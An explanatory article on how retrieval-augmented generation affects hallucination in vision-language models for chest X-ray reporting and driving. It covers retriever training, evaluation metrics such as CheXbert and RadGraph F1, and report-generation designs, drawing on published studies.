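# Retrieval-augmented generation for reducing hallucination in medical and driving models that read images

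## What hallucination and retrieval mean for models that read images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text or, in driving, sometimes control commands. Radiology researchers use such models to draft reports on X-rays and answer questions about scans, and car developers use them to interpret road scenes. The models sometimes describe things that are not in the picture, an error researchers call hallucination. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is one proposed remedy. Before the model answers, a search component looks up outside material, such as reports on similar past patients, a medical guideline or a traffic rule, and passes it to the model with the image. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the answers more reliable or only adds sources to them.

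### Hallucination, omission and misreading

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with radiologists in a study of 478 emergency patients. One patient, a 66-year-old woman with a fever, had a chest X-ray in a Seoul emergency department. All readers judged the film normal, but Lingshu, a vision-language model from Alibaba, reported an endotracheal tube (a breathing tube passed down the windpipe) that she did not have. A CT scan on the same day showed faint hazy patches in both lungs that suggested an atypical pneumonia.

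The tube is a hallucination, a statement in the output that the input image or the established facts do not support. A report that leaves out the hazy patches contains an omission, meaning that a true finding is missing from the output. Judged by the CT scan, everyone who called the film normal made this kind of error. But the patches barely showed on the film, and these readers drew the conclusion it allowed, though it was wrong about the patient. Closer attention to the image might not have prevented the error.

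Other omissions are harder to excuse, such as Lingshu's failure to mention a large pneumothorax (air trapped between lung and chest wall) in a 26-year-old man, which the other models described. On the same film, Google's MedGemma reported the lung tissue compressed by the air but suggested tumour, infection or fluid as explanations. MedGemma misinterpreted a real finding, but this error is hard to separate from hallucination because the film does not support a tumour.

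Researchers draw that boundary in different places, so the published rates differ widely. Lim and colleagues count a statement as hallucination only if nobody could derive it from a single frontal film, such as a patient's history or a comparison with an earlier study. By their definition, even the breathing tube is an ordinary false positive. They found hallucinations in 0.3% to 17.4% of ratings, depending on the model. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, count both invented and omitted findings and report rates of 61.9% to 82.3% for six models on 856 chest X-rays. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, count content that the image contradicts or does not support, and explicitly exclude omissions.

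Fabrication and omission need to be measured separately because a model can easily reduce one by increasing the other. For example, it can avoid all fabrication by writing nothing. Wang and Li combined their six models by vote. When they accepted any finding that a single model mentioned, the fabrication rate was 0.329 and the omission rate was 0.124. When they required three votes, fabrication fell to 0.054 and omission rose to 0.530. A claim that a method reduces hallucination therefore means little without the omission rate.

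### How an image becomes text

Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, usually one list for each small patch. An adapter converts those lists into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model then writes the report one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token,

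$$p(y_i \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}$ are the tokens it has already written.

This formula doesn't require the next word to depend on the image. After the words "no pleural effusion or", the next word in a chest report is very likely "pneumothorax" whatever the image shows, because radiologists write that phrase so often. Lim and colleagues gave each of five models one frontal film and no history. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 and Lingshu still produced comparisons with earlier studies, and MedVersa added a remark about communication with a physician. Such statements are common in the radiologists' reports used for training. Microsoft also built MAIRA-2 to use earlier studies, which may explain why it had the highest hallucination rate of the five.

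In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put visual questions from 20 subject areas to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose non-existent X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs, Gemini-3-Pro reported diseases far more often than normal results. The team also trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray question set with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is mostly because the wording of the questions lets a model trained on the set infer answers without the images, so the result does not show that a model given an X-ray ignores it.

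*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct measurement. On 400 medical questions, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 56.5% correctly with the real image, 43.5% with a blank grey one and 34.5% with none, so the image clearly contributed. A version with further training on medical image questions reached 58.8% with the image and 54.8% without it, so the training had mostly improved the model's guessing.

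The errors that Wang and Li found also fit the explanation of habit. The models most often invented common findings, such as lung opacity and fluid around the lungs, and they missed rarer ones, such as fractures and pneumothorax, more than 70% of the time. How clearly a report is written doesn't indicate whether it is accurate. The radiologists in the Seoul study rated Lingshu's language clear more often than their colleagues' (88.0% against 78.1%), but they recorded an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 43.0% of their ratings of its reports, against 13.9% for their colleagues' reports.

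### The retrieval pipeline

If a language model fills gaps from habit, one response is to hand it a text that fills the gap correctly. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method under its present name, for text only. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For a question $x$, a retriever picked the $k$ passages $z$ that best matched it, and the language model produced an answer $y$ with each passage attached to the question. In the simpler of their two versions the system weighted the results by how well each passage matched:

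$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Retrieval was attractive because knowledge no longer sat only in the model's parameters. People could inspect the retrieved passages and replace them when facts changed. In one test, models with and without retrieval wrote quiz questions in the style of the television show *Jeopardy!*. Human judges compared 452 pairs of questions and found the retrieval model more factual in 42.7% of cases and the model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%.

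Unlike a question about a Wikipedia article, an X-ray contains no words to search for. CLIP, a 2021 system, addressed this by training an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption receive similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Because these embeddings can be compared, a picture can serve as a query for either images or text. *Ask in Any Modality* (Abootorabi, Zobeiri et al., 2025) surveys the systems that followed, including MuRAG and RA-CM3, which search large collections of image-text pairs.

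FactMM-RAG, which Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation*, built for chest X-rays, shows the steps in their plainest form:

1. In advance, an encoder turns each stored X-ray and its report into one embedding. The stored items are the retrieval collection, here 125,417 image-report pairs.
2. A new patient's X-ray arrives, and the same encoder turns it into an embedding $\mathbf{q}$.
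3. The retriever computes the cosine similarity $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d} / (\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert \lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert)$ between the query and every stored embedding $\mathbf{d}$, and returns the report with the highest value. This is the retrieved context, with $k = 1$.
4. A vision-language model receives the new X-ray, the retrieved report and an instruction, and writes its own report.

The encoder's training alone determines what counts as "similar" in step 3. The search returns $k$ items even if nothing in the collection fits. The general scheme of Abootorabi and colleagues instead keeps only items whose score passes a threshold, so it can return no items.

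None of the four steps checks the retrieved report against the X-ray. In the formula for the next token, the report appears after the bar, alongside the image and the instruction, so it also shifts the probabilities. This shift can correct a habitual error, but it can also make the model's output less faithful to the image.

The collection in this example comes from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset of 377,110 chest X-ray images and their free-text reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with identifying details removed. Many experiments on chest X-ray reporting use it for training, retrieval and testing, so their results reflect one hospital's patients and its radiologists' writing habits.

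### What a system can retrieve

FactMM-RAG retrieves reports on other patients. These reports may suggest what to look for and how radiologists would word it, and patients whose X-rays look alike often share a disease. But they aren't evidence about the current patient, who may have different devices in the chest. The typical failure is copying. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) found that their model's reports included a catheter and a missing breast from other patients' reports.

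General knowledge, such as a textbook passage, a guideline or a traffic rule, may be out of date or meant for another situation, and even when it is correct and relevant, it cannot settle what a particular image shows. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) separates two reasons for a wrong reading. A model may lack the medical knowledge of what to look for, or it may have that knowledge and still fail to locate and interpret the relevant region. A guideline can supply missing knowledge but does little to help a model locate and interpret the region. If Lingshu had looked up the rules for positioning breathing tubes, it could have cited them accurately and still described a tube that did not exist.

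Of these materials, only the patient's own record (earlier films, earlier reports, the reason for the referral) is evidence about this patient. Radiologists routinely use it. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the radiologist describes fluid in the lungs as "slightly improved compared to the prior exam", a comparison that other patients' records could not supply. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) covers systems that use earlier studies, and *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model that drafts reports from images, earlier studies and clinical context. However, a record can be out of date. A tube on Monday's film may have been removed by Wednesday, and a model that repeats Monday's report will still describe it.

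Much the same division applies to driving systems. A stored scene from another junction may show a green light when the light ahead is red, and a rule about red lights does not help a model that has misread the colour.

### How researchers score the output

Most scores compare the generated report with the one a radiologist wrote, called the reference. Take a list of conditions, and let $TP$ be the number that both reports affirm, $FP$ the number that only the generated report affirms, and $FN$ the number that only the reference affirms. Then

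$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \quad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An invented condition lowers precision, and an omitted one lowers recall. In one case from Sun and colleagues, the reference contains four conditions and a generated report names three of them and no others, so precision is 1, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.86. Because F1 combines the two errors, it can rise even when invented findings increase, if recall improves enough.

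CheXbert F1 applies this to a fixed list of chest X-ray conditions. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to read a report and mark 13 observations as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, plus a fourteenth label for "no finding". The labeller reads only the report, not the X-ray. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, it scored 0.798 against a radiologist's labels, compared with 0.805 for a second radiologist. Its score on "no finding" was only 0.640.

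Papers compute CheXbert F1 in several ways. Micro-averaging pools all the decisions, so common conditions affect the score most, while macro-averaging gives every condition equal weight. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) reports scores for all 14 labels and for a subset of five: collapsed lung tissue, enlarged heart, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. Sun and colleagues use only the five. The subset excludes medical devices, so the breathing tube Lingshu hallucinated would not have lowered its score on that version.

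RadGraph F1 measures more detail. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) breaks a report into entities and relations. An entity is a body part or an observation, and each observation is marked as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. A relation links two entities. An observation can be located at a body part, or it can modify or suggest another observation. The score in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* is the mean of the F1 for entities and the F1 for relations. In another of Sun and colleagues' cases, two generated reports match the reference perfectly on CheXbert's labels, but their RadGraph scores are 0.333 and 0.526. Both reports call the heart mildly enlarged where the radiologist wrote moderately, a difference that CheXbert's labels cannot capture.

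The older scores count shared words. BLEU measures how many of the generated report's word sequences, usually up to four words long, also occur in the reference, with a penalty for brevity. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Suppose the reference reads "There is a right pneumothorax. There is no pleural effusion." and the model writes "There is no right pneumothorax. There is a pleural effusion." Both texts contain the same ten words, and eight of them line up, so ROUGE-L is 0.8. BLEU is about 0.49 without punctuation. For comparison, FactMM-RAG averages a ROUGE-L of 0.307 on MIMIC-CXR. But the model's report reverses both findings, so its CheXbert F1 for these two conditions is zero.

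The clinical scores are better than this but still far from a radiologist's judgement. In *RadOT-Eval* (2026), the rank correlation between score and number of errors on one set of 100 report pairs was 0.11 for four-word BLEU, 0.29 for RadGraph F1 and 0.49 for CheXbert. All of these scores also treat the reference report as correct, even when it is wrong. The woman in Seoul had a pneumonia that the readers did not see on her film. If the reference had called the film normal, a model that reported the hazy patches would have lost precision, as if it had hallucinated them.

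## How a retriever finds similar cases, and what it counts as similar

The retriever in FactMM-RAG returns the stored report whose embedding is closest to that of the new X-ray. The encoder learns which embeddings should be close together from its training examples, not from a written definition of similarity. For most medical retrievers, those examples are images paired with whatever text came with them.

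### Contrastive training

The usual method is contrastive training, the one behind CLIP. It adjusts the image encoder and the text encoder by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ reports.
2. Turn every image and every report into an embedding.
3. Compute the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between each image $i$ and each report $j$.
4. Adjust both encoders so that each image becomes more similar to its own report and less similar to the other $N-1$.

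The loss for image $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the encoders assign to the correct report, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the most similar report. A second term of the same form uses the probability of the correct image given each report.

Suppose a batch has three patients, whose reports read "Small right pleural effusion", "There is a little fluid around the right lung", and "The lungs are clear". If the first X-ray has similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 to the three reports, and $\tau$ is 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0007, and the loss is 0.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the first similarity and reducing the other two. The push to reduce each of those two is proportional to the report's probability, so it is about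 400 times as strong for the second report as for the third. But the second report also describes the first X-ray correctly, so the stronger push is to separate two patients who have the same disease.

Researchers call the second report a false negative because training treats it as a mismatch although it fits. False negatives are very common in radiology because reports repeat the same few statements. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) counts them in real MIMIC-CXR batches of 128. For the sentence "No lung opacity", standard training treats an average of 84.9 images per batch as mismatches even though they fit, which is two thirds of all the supposed mismatches. The average is 13.7 for "Lung opacity" and 2.1 for "fracture", where even a few may matter because the encoder is trained on so few fractures. *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language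 Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding* (2025) describes the same problem in CT, giving the example of two patients who differ in most respects but both have a swollen pancreas with fluid around it.

Several encoders are designed to correct this. According to *SCCL-DT* (2026), MedCLIP derives its training targets from medical knowledge, and later methods use the similarity between reports to find or reweight the doubtful pairs. BiomedCLIP, a frequent baseline in this research, relies instead on scale, with 15 million training pairs of images and text from biomedical articles.

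### What else the embeddings record

The loss falls whenever the encoders pick up any feature that distinguishes one image-text pair from the others in the batch, whether that is the disease, the body part, the view or the equipment. Sun and colleagues reproduce one stored report that begins by noting a single portable radiograph and ends with a list of pacing leads, wires and surgical clips. An encoder could match that report to its X-ray from the hardware alone. In BiomedCLIP's mixed training set, recognising that an image is a chest X-ray probably rules out most of the wrong captions.

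The embeddings do carry such information. *DDxBasis* (2026) breaks the chest X-ray embeddings of a frozen encoder (one that receives no further training) into their main axes of variation. Some axes follow lung opacity, pleural fluid and heart size, while others follow the film's brightness, its rotation, and whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of 18 public encoders. On average, these classifiers correctly identified which of 15 manufacturers made the scanner for 85.7% of chest X-rays, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common manufacturer.

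This would do little harm if disease still dominated the ranking. To test that, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues showed a radiologist 300 sets of three chest X-rays, each with a reference and two candidates, and asked which candidate was clinically more similar to the reference. The encoders placed the radiologist's choice closer to the reference in 42.7% to 51.3% of sets, and none did significantly better than chance. BiomedCLIP agreed with the radiologist in 46.3%. The task is partly subjective, since a second radiologist who judged 100 of the sets made the same choice in only 73. In most sets, the findings also did not single out one candidate. But the encoders still did no better than chance on the 77 sets where only one candidate shared a finding with the reference.

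The same embeddings contain a good deal of information about disease. A simple classifier trained on BiomedCLIP's embeddings reached an average AUROC of 0.765 over 14 chest findings. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random case with the finding above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance.) The classifier learns which directions in the embedding matter for a given disease, whereas cosine similarity uses all of them and depends most on those with large variation, whether that variation comes from pneumonia or the scanner.

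In CT, too, features that work well for classifying abnormalities can work poorly for retrieving similar cases. Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, placed one scan with a given abnormality among 99 without it and ranked all 100 by similarity to another scan with that abnormality. The best of five encoders ranked the matching scan in the top ten 13.3% of the time, against 10% by chance. Classifiers trained on that encoder's features had an average AUROC of 0.870 for the same 18 abnormalities. The researchers suggest that scanner, protocol and the extent of the scan dominate the similarity, though they did not test this. They recommend keyword search instead.

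Whole-image embeddings also lose small findings. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied X-rays in which a typical nodule covers about 0.2% of the film. The team added tiny marks and blurred patches to clean X-rays and trained classifiers to spot the altered films. Classifiers using whole-image embeddings from five encoders, including BiomedCLIP, performed at chance, while those using the average of only the altered patch's features were almost perfect. On real nodules, masses and calcifications, features from the lesion's region gave an AUROC of at least 0.899 for every encoder. The encoders therefore capture the lesion, but condensing the image into a single embedding discards it. Selecting the lesion's features required an outline of the lesion, which a new patient's film doesn't have.

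The choice of encoder therefore affects which cases the retriever finds, as well as quality. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared 18 encoders and found that any two shared, on average, fewer than one of the ten nearest neighbours they each found for a chest X-ray. A hospital that replaced its encoder would give the language model almost entirely different cases.

### Training on matching facts

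Ordinary contrastive training treats only an X-ray's own report as a correct match. FactMM-RAG, by Sun and colleagues, also uses contrastive training, but it accepts other patients' reports as correct matches if they state nearly the same facts.

To find them, they run RadGraph over every training report and compare the resulting lists of entities and relations. The labels must match too, so "effusion" in one report does not match "no effusion" in another. If $\hat{q}$ and $\hat{d}$ are the lists for two reports, their factual similarity is

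$$s(q,d) = \frac{2\,|\hat{q} \cap \hat{d}|}{|\hat{q}| + |\hat{d}|}.$$

For example, if one report yields ten entries, the other yields eight, and they have six in common, the similarity is 12/18, or about 0.67.

Reports whose similarity to $q$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$ form the set $N_q$ of additional correct partners for that patient's X-ray. The team also tried a second threshold, on how many of five CheXbert conditions the two reports agree on. Raising the RadGraph threshold improved the results until it excluded too many useful pairs. A high enough RadGraph threshold made the second threshold unnecessary. To save computation, the team trained on only each X-ray's own report and its two best matches.

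The encoder is MARVEL, which can embed an image, a text or the two together. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{q} \sum_{d^+ \in N_q} \log \frac{e^{f(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{d^-} e^{f(q,d^-)/\tau}},$$

where $f$ is the cosine similarity and the $d^-$ are mismatches, at first the other items in the batch and later deliberately difficult ones. In the example of the three patients, the second report could now serve as a $d^+$ for the first X-ray, and training would pull the two together.

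The team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a general vision-language model, as the generator, with one pass through the training set. Each example contained an X-ray, the report the retriever found for it, and the true report as the target. They removed retrieved reports that came from the same patient, since the generator could otherwise have learned to copy the answer. They repeated the fine-tuning for each retriever they compared.

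The table shows CheXbert F1 on the MIMIC-CXR test set for five conditions. The middle column gives the score for the retrieved report, treated as the answer, and the last column gives the score for the report LLaVA wrote using the retrieved one.

| Retriever | Retrieved report, copied | Generated report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.496 |
| GLoRIA | 0.346 | 0.476 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.516 | 0.501 |
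| BiomedCLIP | – | 0.502 |
| CLIP | 0.341 | 0.507 |
| MedCLIP | 0.539 | 0.517 |
| Med-MARVEL | 0.550 | 0.537 |
| FactMM-RAG | 0.605 | 0.602 |
| Oracle | 0.992 | 0.972 |

(The paper gives BiomedCLIP the same four scores for copied and generated reports, probably by mistake, so the table omits the copied one.)

The first five retrievers are off-the-shelf encoders, and retrieval with them made little difference. The best gained 0.021 over no retrieval, and GLoRIA, which was designed for radiology, lost 0.020. CLIP retrieved reports as poor as GLoRIA's, yet its generator still gained slightly. GLoRIA also helped on a second test set, 1,000 reports from Stanford's CheXpert collection, where it raised the score from 0.371 to 0.397. Its loss on the first set is therefore weak evidence that bad retrieval does harm, and better evidence that retrieval doesn't guarantee an improvement. ORGan, which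 plans its observations before writing and retrieves nothing, scored 0.541, higher than all five.

Med-MARVEL is the same kind of encoder as FactMM-RAG's, but it was trained only on pairs of an X-ray and the same patient's report. The difference between Med-MARVEL's score of 0.537 and FactMM-RAG's 0.602 is therefore an estimate of how much the fact-based pairs contribute. Some of that difference may come from the pretrained encoder the team started with, because FactMM-RAG scored between 0.572 and 0.602 depending on which one they used. When they started from Med-MARVEL, fact-based training raised the score to 0.581. On the CheXpert collection, which neither system had trained on, the gap was smaller, with FactMM-RAG scoring 0.475 and Med-MARVEL 0.454.

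The oracle looks up the true report and picks the stored report that agrees with it best, which no real system can do. Copying that stored report scored 0.992, which means that for almost every test patient the collection contains a report with the same answers on the five conditions. This is unsurprising, since five yes-or-no conditions allow only 32 combinations and the collection holds far more reports than that. On RadGraph, which measures finer detail, the oracle's reports scored only 0.429. Reports generated with the oracle's report as a reference scored 0.972, which shows how closely a generator can follow its reference. This generator had also trained with oracle reports, so it could learn to rely on them. LLaVA models trained with CLIP's or GLoRIA's unreliable reports scored far above those reports, which suggests that the models had learned to rely on them less.

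FactMM-RAG's generator added nothing measurable on the five conditions, where copying the retrieved report without any language model scored 0.605. The generator did slightly better on RadGraph F1, at 0.257 against 0.249 for copying and 0.234 for no retrieval. In one printed case, the retrieved report described a pacemaker with three leads, and the generated report correctly gave two. It also correctly added the patient's earlier heart surgery, which the retrieved report didn't mention. But it left out the fluid on the patient's right side, which the retrieved report had correctly included.

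FactMM-RAG's gain of 0.106 over no retrieval is large for this field, but RadGraph both selects the training pairs and computes one of the scores. CheXbert F1 is a partial check on this overlap, because it rose even with the RadGraph threshold alone. No radiologist read the reports, and the F1 scores do not separate invented findings from omissions. The results show that reports agree better with the reference when the retriever matches on facts, but not that the model hallucinates less.

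### Matching by region and by attribute

Two patients may have the same heart problem and nothing else in common, and this is lost in a single score that compares their whole reports, even if the score is based on facts. *RadIR* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets the user name the region to compare. It splits the reports in MIMIC-CXR and in a chest CT collection into 2.6 million findings attached to 90 anatomical structures. The similarity of two images "with respect to the heart" is then the similarity of their reports' findings about the heart. In the first stage of training, on whole images, the loss leaves out any mismatched pair whose reports are too alike, which removes many of the false negatives.

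Zhang and colleagues tested RadIR by measuring what share of the images with closely matching reports appeared among the first few results. For whole chest X-rays, RadIR placed 5.2% of them in the top five, compared with 2.0% for BiomedCLIP and 3.1% for MedCLIP. For named regions, it averaged 26.6%, compared with 20.0% and 21.5%. The competitors could not take a region as input and had to use whole-image embeddings, so part of RadIR's advantage there comes from being told which region to compare. On whole images, even a specialised retriever is still far from reliably finding the closest cases. The method also relies on the radiologist having written down everything important. If two reports both fail to mention a nodule, RadIR treats the patients as alike in that respect.

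Other recent systems build the region into the encoder. *CheXtriev* (2026) combines features from separate anatomical regions and improves retrieval most for less common findings. *Spatio-Temporal and Clinical Conditioning for Fine-Grained Radiology Report Retrieval* (2026) retrieves single sentences for each region instead of a whole report. Its search accounts for the reason for the examination and changes since the patient's previous X-ray. *MonteRET* (2026) applies a related idea to chest CT, using suspected conditions to guide retrieval. It improved recall in particular, which means fewer omissions.

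Text encoders also have difficulty with side and size, because descriptions that disagree on them can differ by a single word. In *QureRadEmbed*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general text encoder could match a short description to whichever of two others had the same side or the closer size. It chose correctly in 66.1% of the tests on side and 52.1% of those on size, where guessing gives 50%. The team, at the company Qure.ai, then trained the encoder on pairs scored by explicit rules, which give agreement on presence and size a weight of 2.5, for instance, and agreement on side a weight of 1.0. After training, it ranked the candidates correctly in 99.6% of such constructed examples. The improvement on real reports was smaller. Given the findings section of a chest X-ray report from the public Open-I collection, the encoder ranked the matching conclusion first in 10.5%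 of cases, up from 6.6%. QureRadEmbed also compares text with text, so a system that starts from an X-ray could use it only after obtaining a description of the image.

All these methods rely on radiologists' reports on past patients, but the new patient has no report yet. The retriever still has to infer from the image which facts to match, so it can retrieve an abnormal report for a normal X-ray. To handle such errors, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) estimates how reliable each piece of retrieved evidence is before the generator uses it.

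### Training the retriever on the model's answers

Mazor and Hope (2026), in *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models*, train the retriever to find items that lead the model to the right answer, rather than items that fit a set definition of similarity. Their system, CLARE, classifies medical images and answers questions about them, but does not write reports. It retrieves captioned figures from medical articles and chest X-rays with their reports.

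Training has two stages. In the first, Mazor and Hope fine-tune the vision-language model to answer with a retrieved image and its text in the prompt. In the second, they freeze that model and train the retriever. For each training question they take a set of retrieved items $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and let the model answer once with each. If $a$ is the correct answer and $q$ the question with its image, the usefulness of item $k$ is

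$$p_k = \frac{p(a \mid z_k, q)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(a \mid z_i, q)}.$$

The retriever computes a weight $r_k$ for each item from its similarity to the image. The target weight $p_k$ is proportional to the probability the model gives the correct answer when it uses item $k$. Training reduces the divergence $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k / r_k)$ between the two sets of weights. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with one item and 0.3 with another. Dividing each by their sum gives target weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the retriever weighted the items 0.4 and 0.6 because the second looked more like the image, the divergence would be about 0.25, and training would move weight to the first. At test time, the model answers separately with each of four retrieved items, and the system averages the answers using the retriever's weights.

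Mazor and Hope tried this with two general-purpose models, Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) and Pixtral (12 billion). The table shows average accuracy on five classification sets and on the closed questions (mostly yes or no) from three question sets.

| | Qwen2-VL, classification | Pixtral, classification | Qwen2-VL, questions | Pixtral, questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
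| Retrieval, retriever not trained | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| CLARE | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Oracle choice among CLARE's answers | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Retrieval helped in every column of the results table, and training the retriever added another 0.02 or 0.03. The improvement also held when Mazor and Hope started from BiomedCLIP instead of a general encoder. Training took little data, with as few as 546 images in one set. They also tested whether the retrieved items had become more relevant by giving GPT-5.2 the correct answer and the items found before and after training. For Qwen2-VL, GPT-5.2 chose the new item in 41% of comparisons and the old one in 26%, and the rest were ties.

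They pay special attention to cases where the model's answer changes with the retrieved item, for example "benign" with one ultrasound image and "malignant" with another. With Qwen2-VL, such cases made up between 3% and 93% of each dataset. Even without retrieval, the model did worse on these cases, averaging 0.40 in classification compared with 0.64 on the rest. Accuracy on them was 0.45 with ordinary retrieval and 0.58 with CLARE, while accuracy on the other cases was 0.70 with both. However, the average gives each dataset equal weight, and the breast ultrasound set, where accuracy doubled from 0.40 to 0.80, contributes about five images at most. Without that set, the gain is about 0.06. Pixtral's average rose from 0.46 to 0.54.

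The paper's claim that models make poor use of what they retrieve rests on the bottom row of the table. This row is an oracle, which selects the correct answer if the model gave it with any of the retrieved items. The useful item was often among the four, but averaging lost it. However, the gap between the oracle and averaging overstates how much useful evidence the model failed to use, because two different answers to a yes-or-no question always include the right one, even if the model guessed both times.

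Picking the useful item in advance proved difficult. Mazor and Hope gave OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, the new image and the four retrieved items and asked it to choose the most informative one. On the hard skin-lesion cases, Qwen2-VL scored 0.42 with o3's choice and 0.57 with CLARE's weighted average. On breast ultrasound the two methods tied. In a separate test, they gave the trained model random items in place of the retrieved ones. Its scores differed by at most 0.06 from its scores with no items.

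## How retrieved reports and images are used to write clinical reports

After retrieving reports on other patients, the system must produce one about the current patient. Developers have tried four ways of doing this. The system can output the retrieved text unchanged. It can put the retrieved reports into the prompt of a frozen model, which then writes the new report. It can write a draft first, then use the retrieved reports to check and revise it. Or developers can train the model with retrieved reports in its input, as in FactMM-RAG, so that it learns how much to rely on them. These designs differ considerably in how much the patient's own image can affect the text after retrieval.

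### Reusing stored text

*Retrieval-Based Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Endo, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) introduced CXR-RePaiR, a system that compares the embedding of a new X-ray with the embeddings of stored reports and outputs the closest text rather than generating new text. On the CheXpert collection, which was outside its training data, it reached an average F1 of 0.352. It matched or beat earlier report generators on clinical measures.

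Every sentence in such a system's report comes from a radiologist's report on a real patient, but it may be false of the new patient. For example, "the effusion has decreased since the previous film" cannot be right if the new patient has no earlier film. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) traced these invented comparisons to the hospital reports used for training.

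Ramesh and colleagues tried two ways of removing the comparisons from the reports. In one, GPT-3 rewrote each report after seeing a few examples. In the other, BioBERT, a smaller language model for biomedical text, marked the words to delete. They then retrained CXR-RePaiR on the cleaned reports and named the result CXR-ReDonE, which they report eliminates nearly all the invented references. Its average BERTScore, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, was 0.2351, an absolute improvement of 2.57%. PhysioNet, a repository of medical data, distributes the cleaned collection, which has 371,951 report summaries for training and 2,188 expert-edited ones for testing.

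Removing references to earlier exams from the reports works well for a system that copies their text, since it can only copy what is there. But this also removes wording that a system would need when an earlier film does exist. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead uses preference fine-tuning to make the model less likely to invent prior exams.

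Some systems still reuse stored reports. In *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction*, Halici, Cebeci and colleagues (2026) generate a report from a microscope slide, then compare its text with a collection of reference reports. If they find a very similar one, they output that one instead. They describe this as verification, but the comparison doesn't use the slide. If the model mistakes a benign lesion for a cancer, the most similar reference report will probably describe a cancer too.

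### Retrieved text in the prompt of a frozen model

Ranjit, Ganapathy and Manuel, in *Retrieval Augmented Chest X-Ray Report Generation using OpenAI GPT models*, summarised retrieved text instead of copying it. Their system retrieves radiology text for an X-ray and passes it to a general-purpose model such as GPT-4, which writes the report. They say that this limits hallucination, and it may well make the language model less likely to add findings of its own. But the model receives only the retrieved text, not the X-ray, so it cannot detect when a retrieved finding is absent from the X-ray.

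Samanta (2026), in *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search*, adds two safeguards to this design. The draft must cite the retrieved cases, and the system gives no answer when its confidence is low. The main result is a recall above 0.95 for clinically relevant findings among the top five retrieved cases. This measures the search, and a draft can still use the wrong finding from a good set of cases. The citations point to other patients' reports, so they show where a sentence came from but not whether it is true of the current patient.

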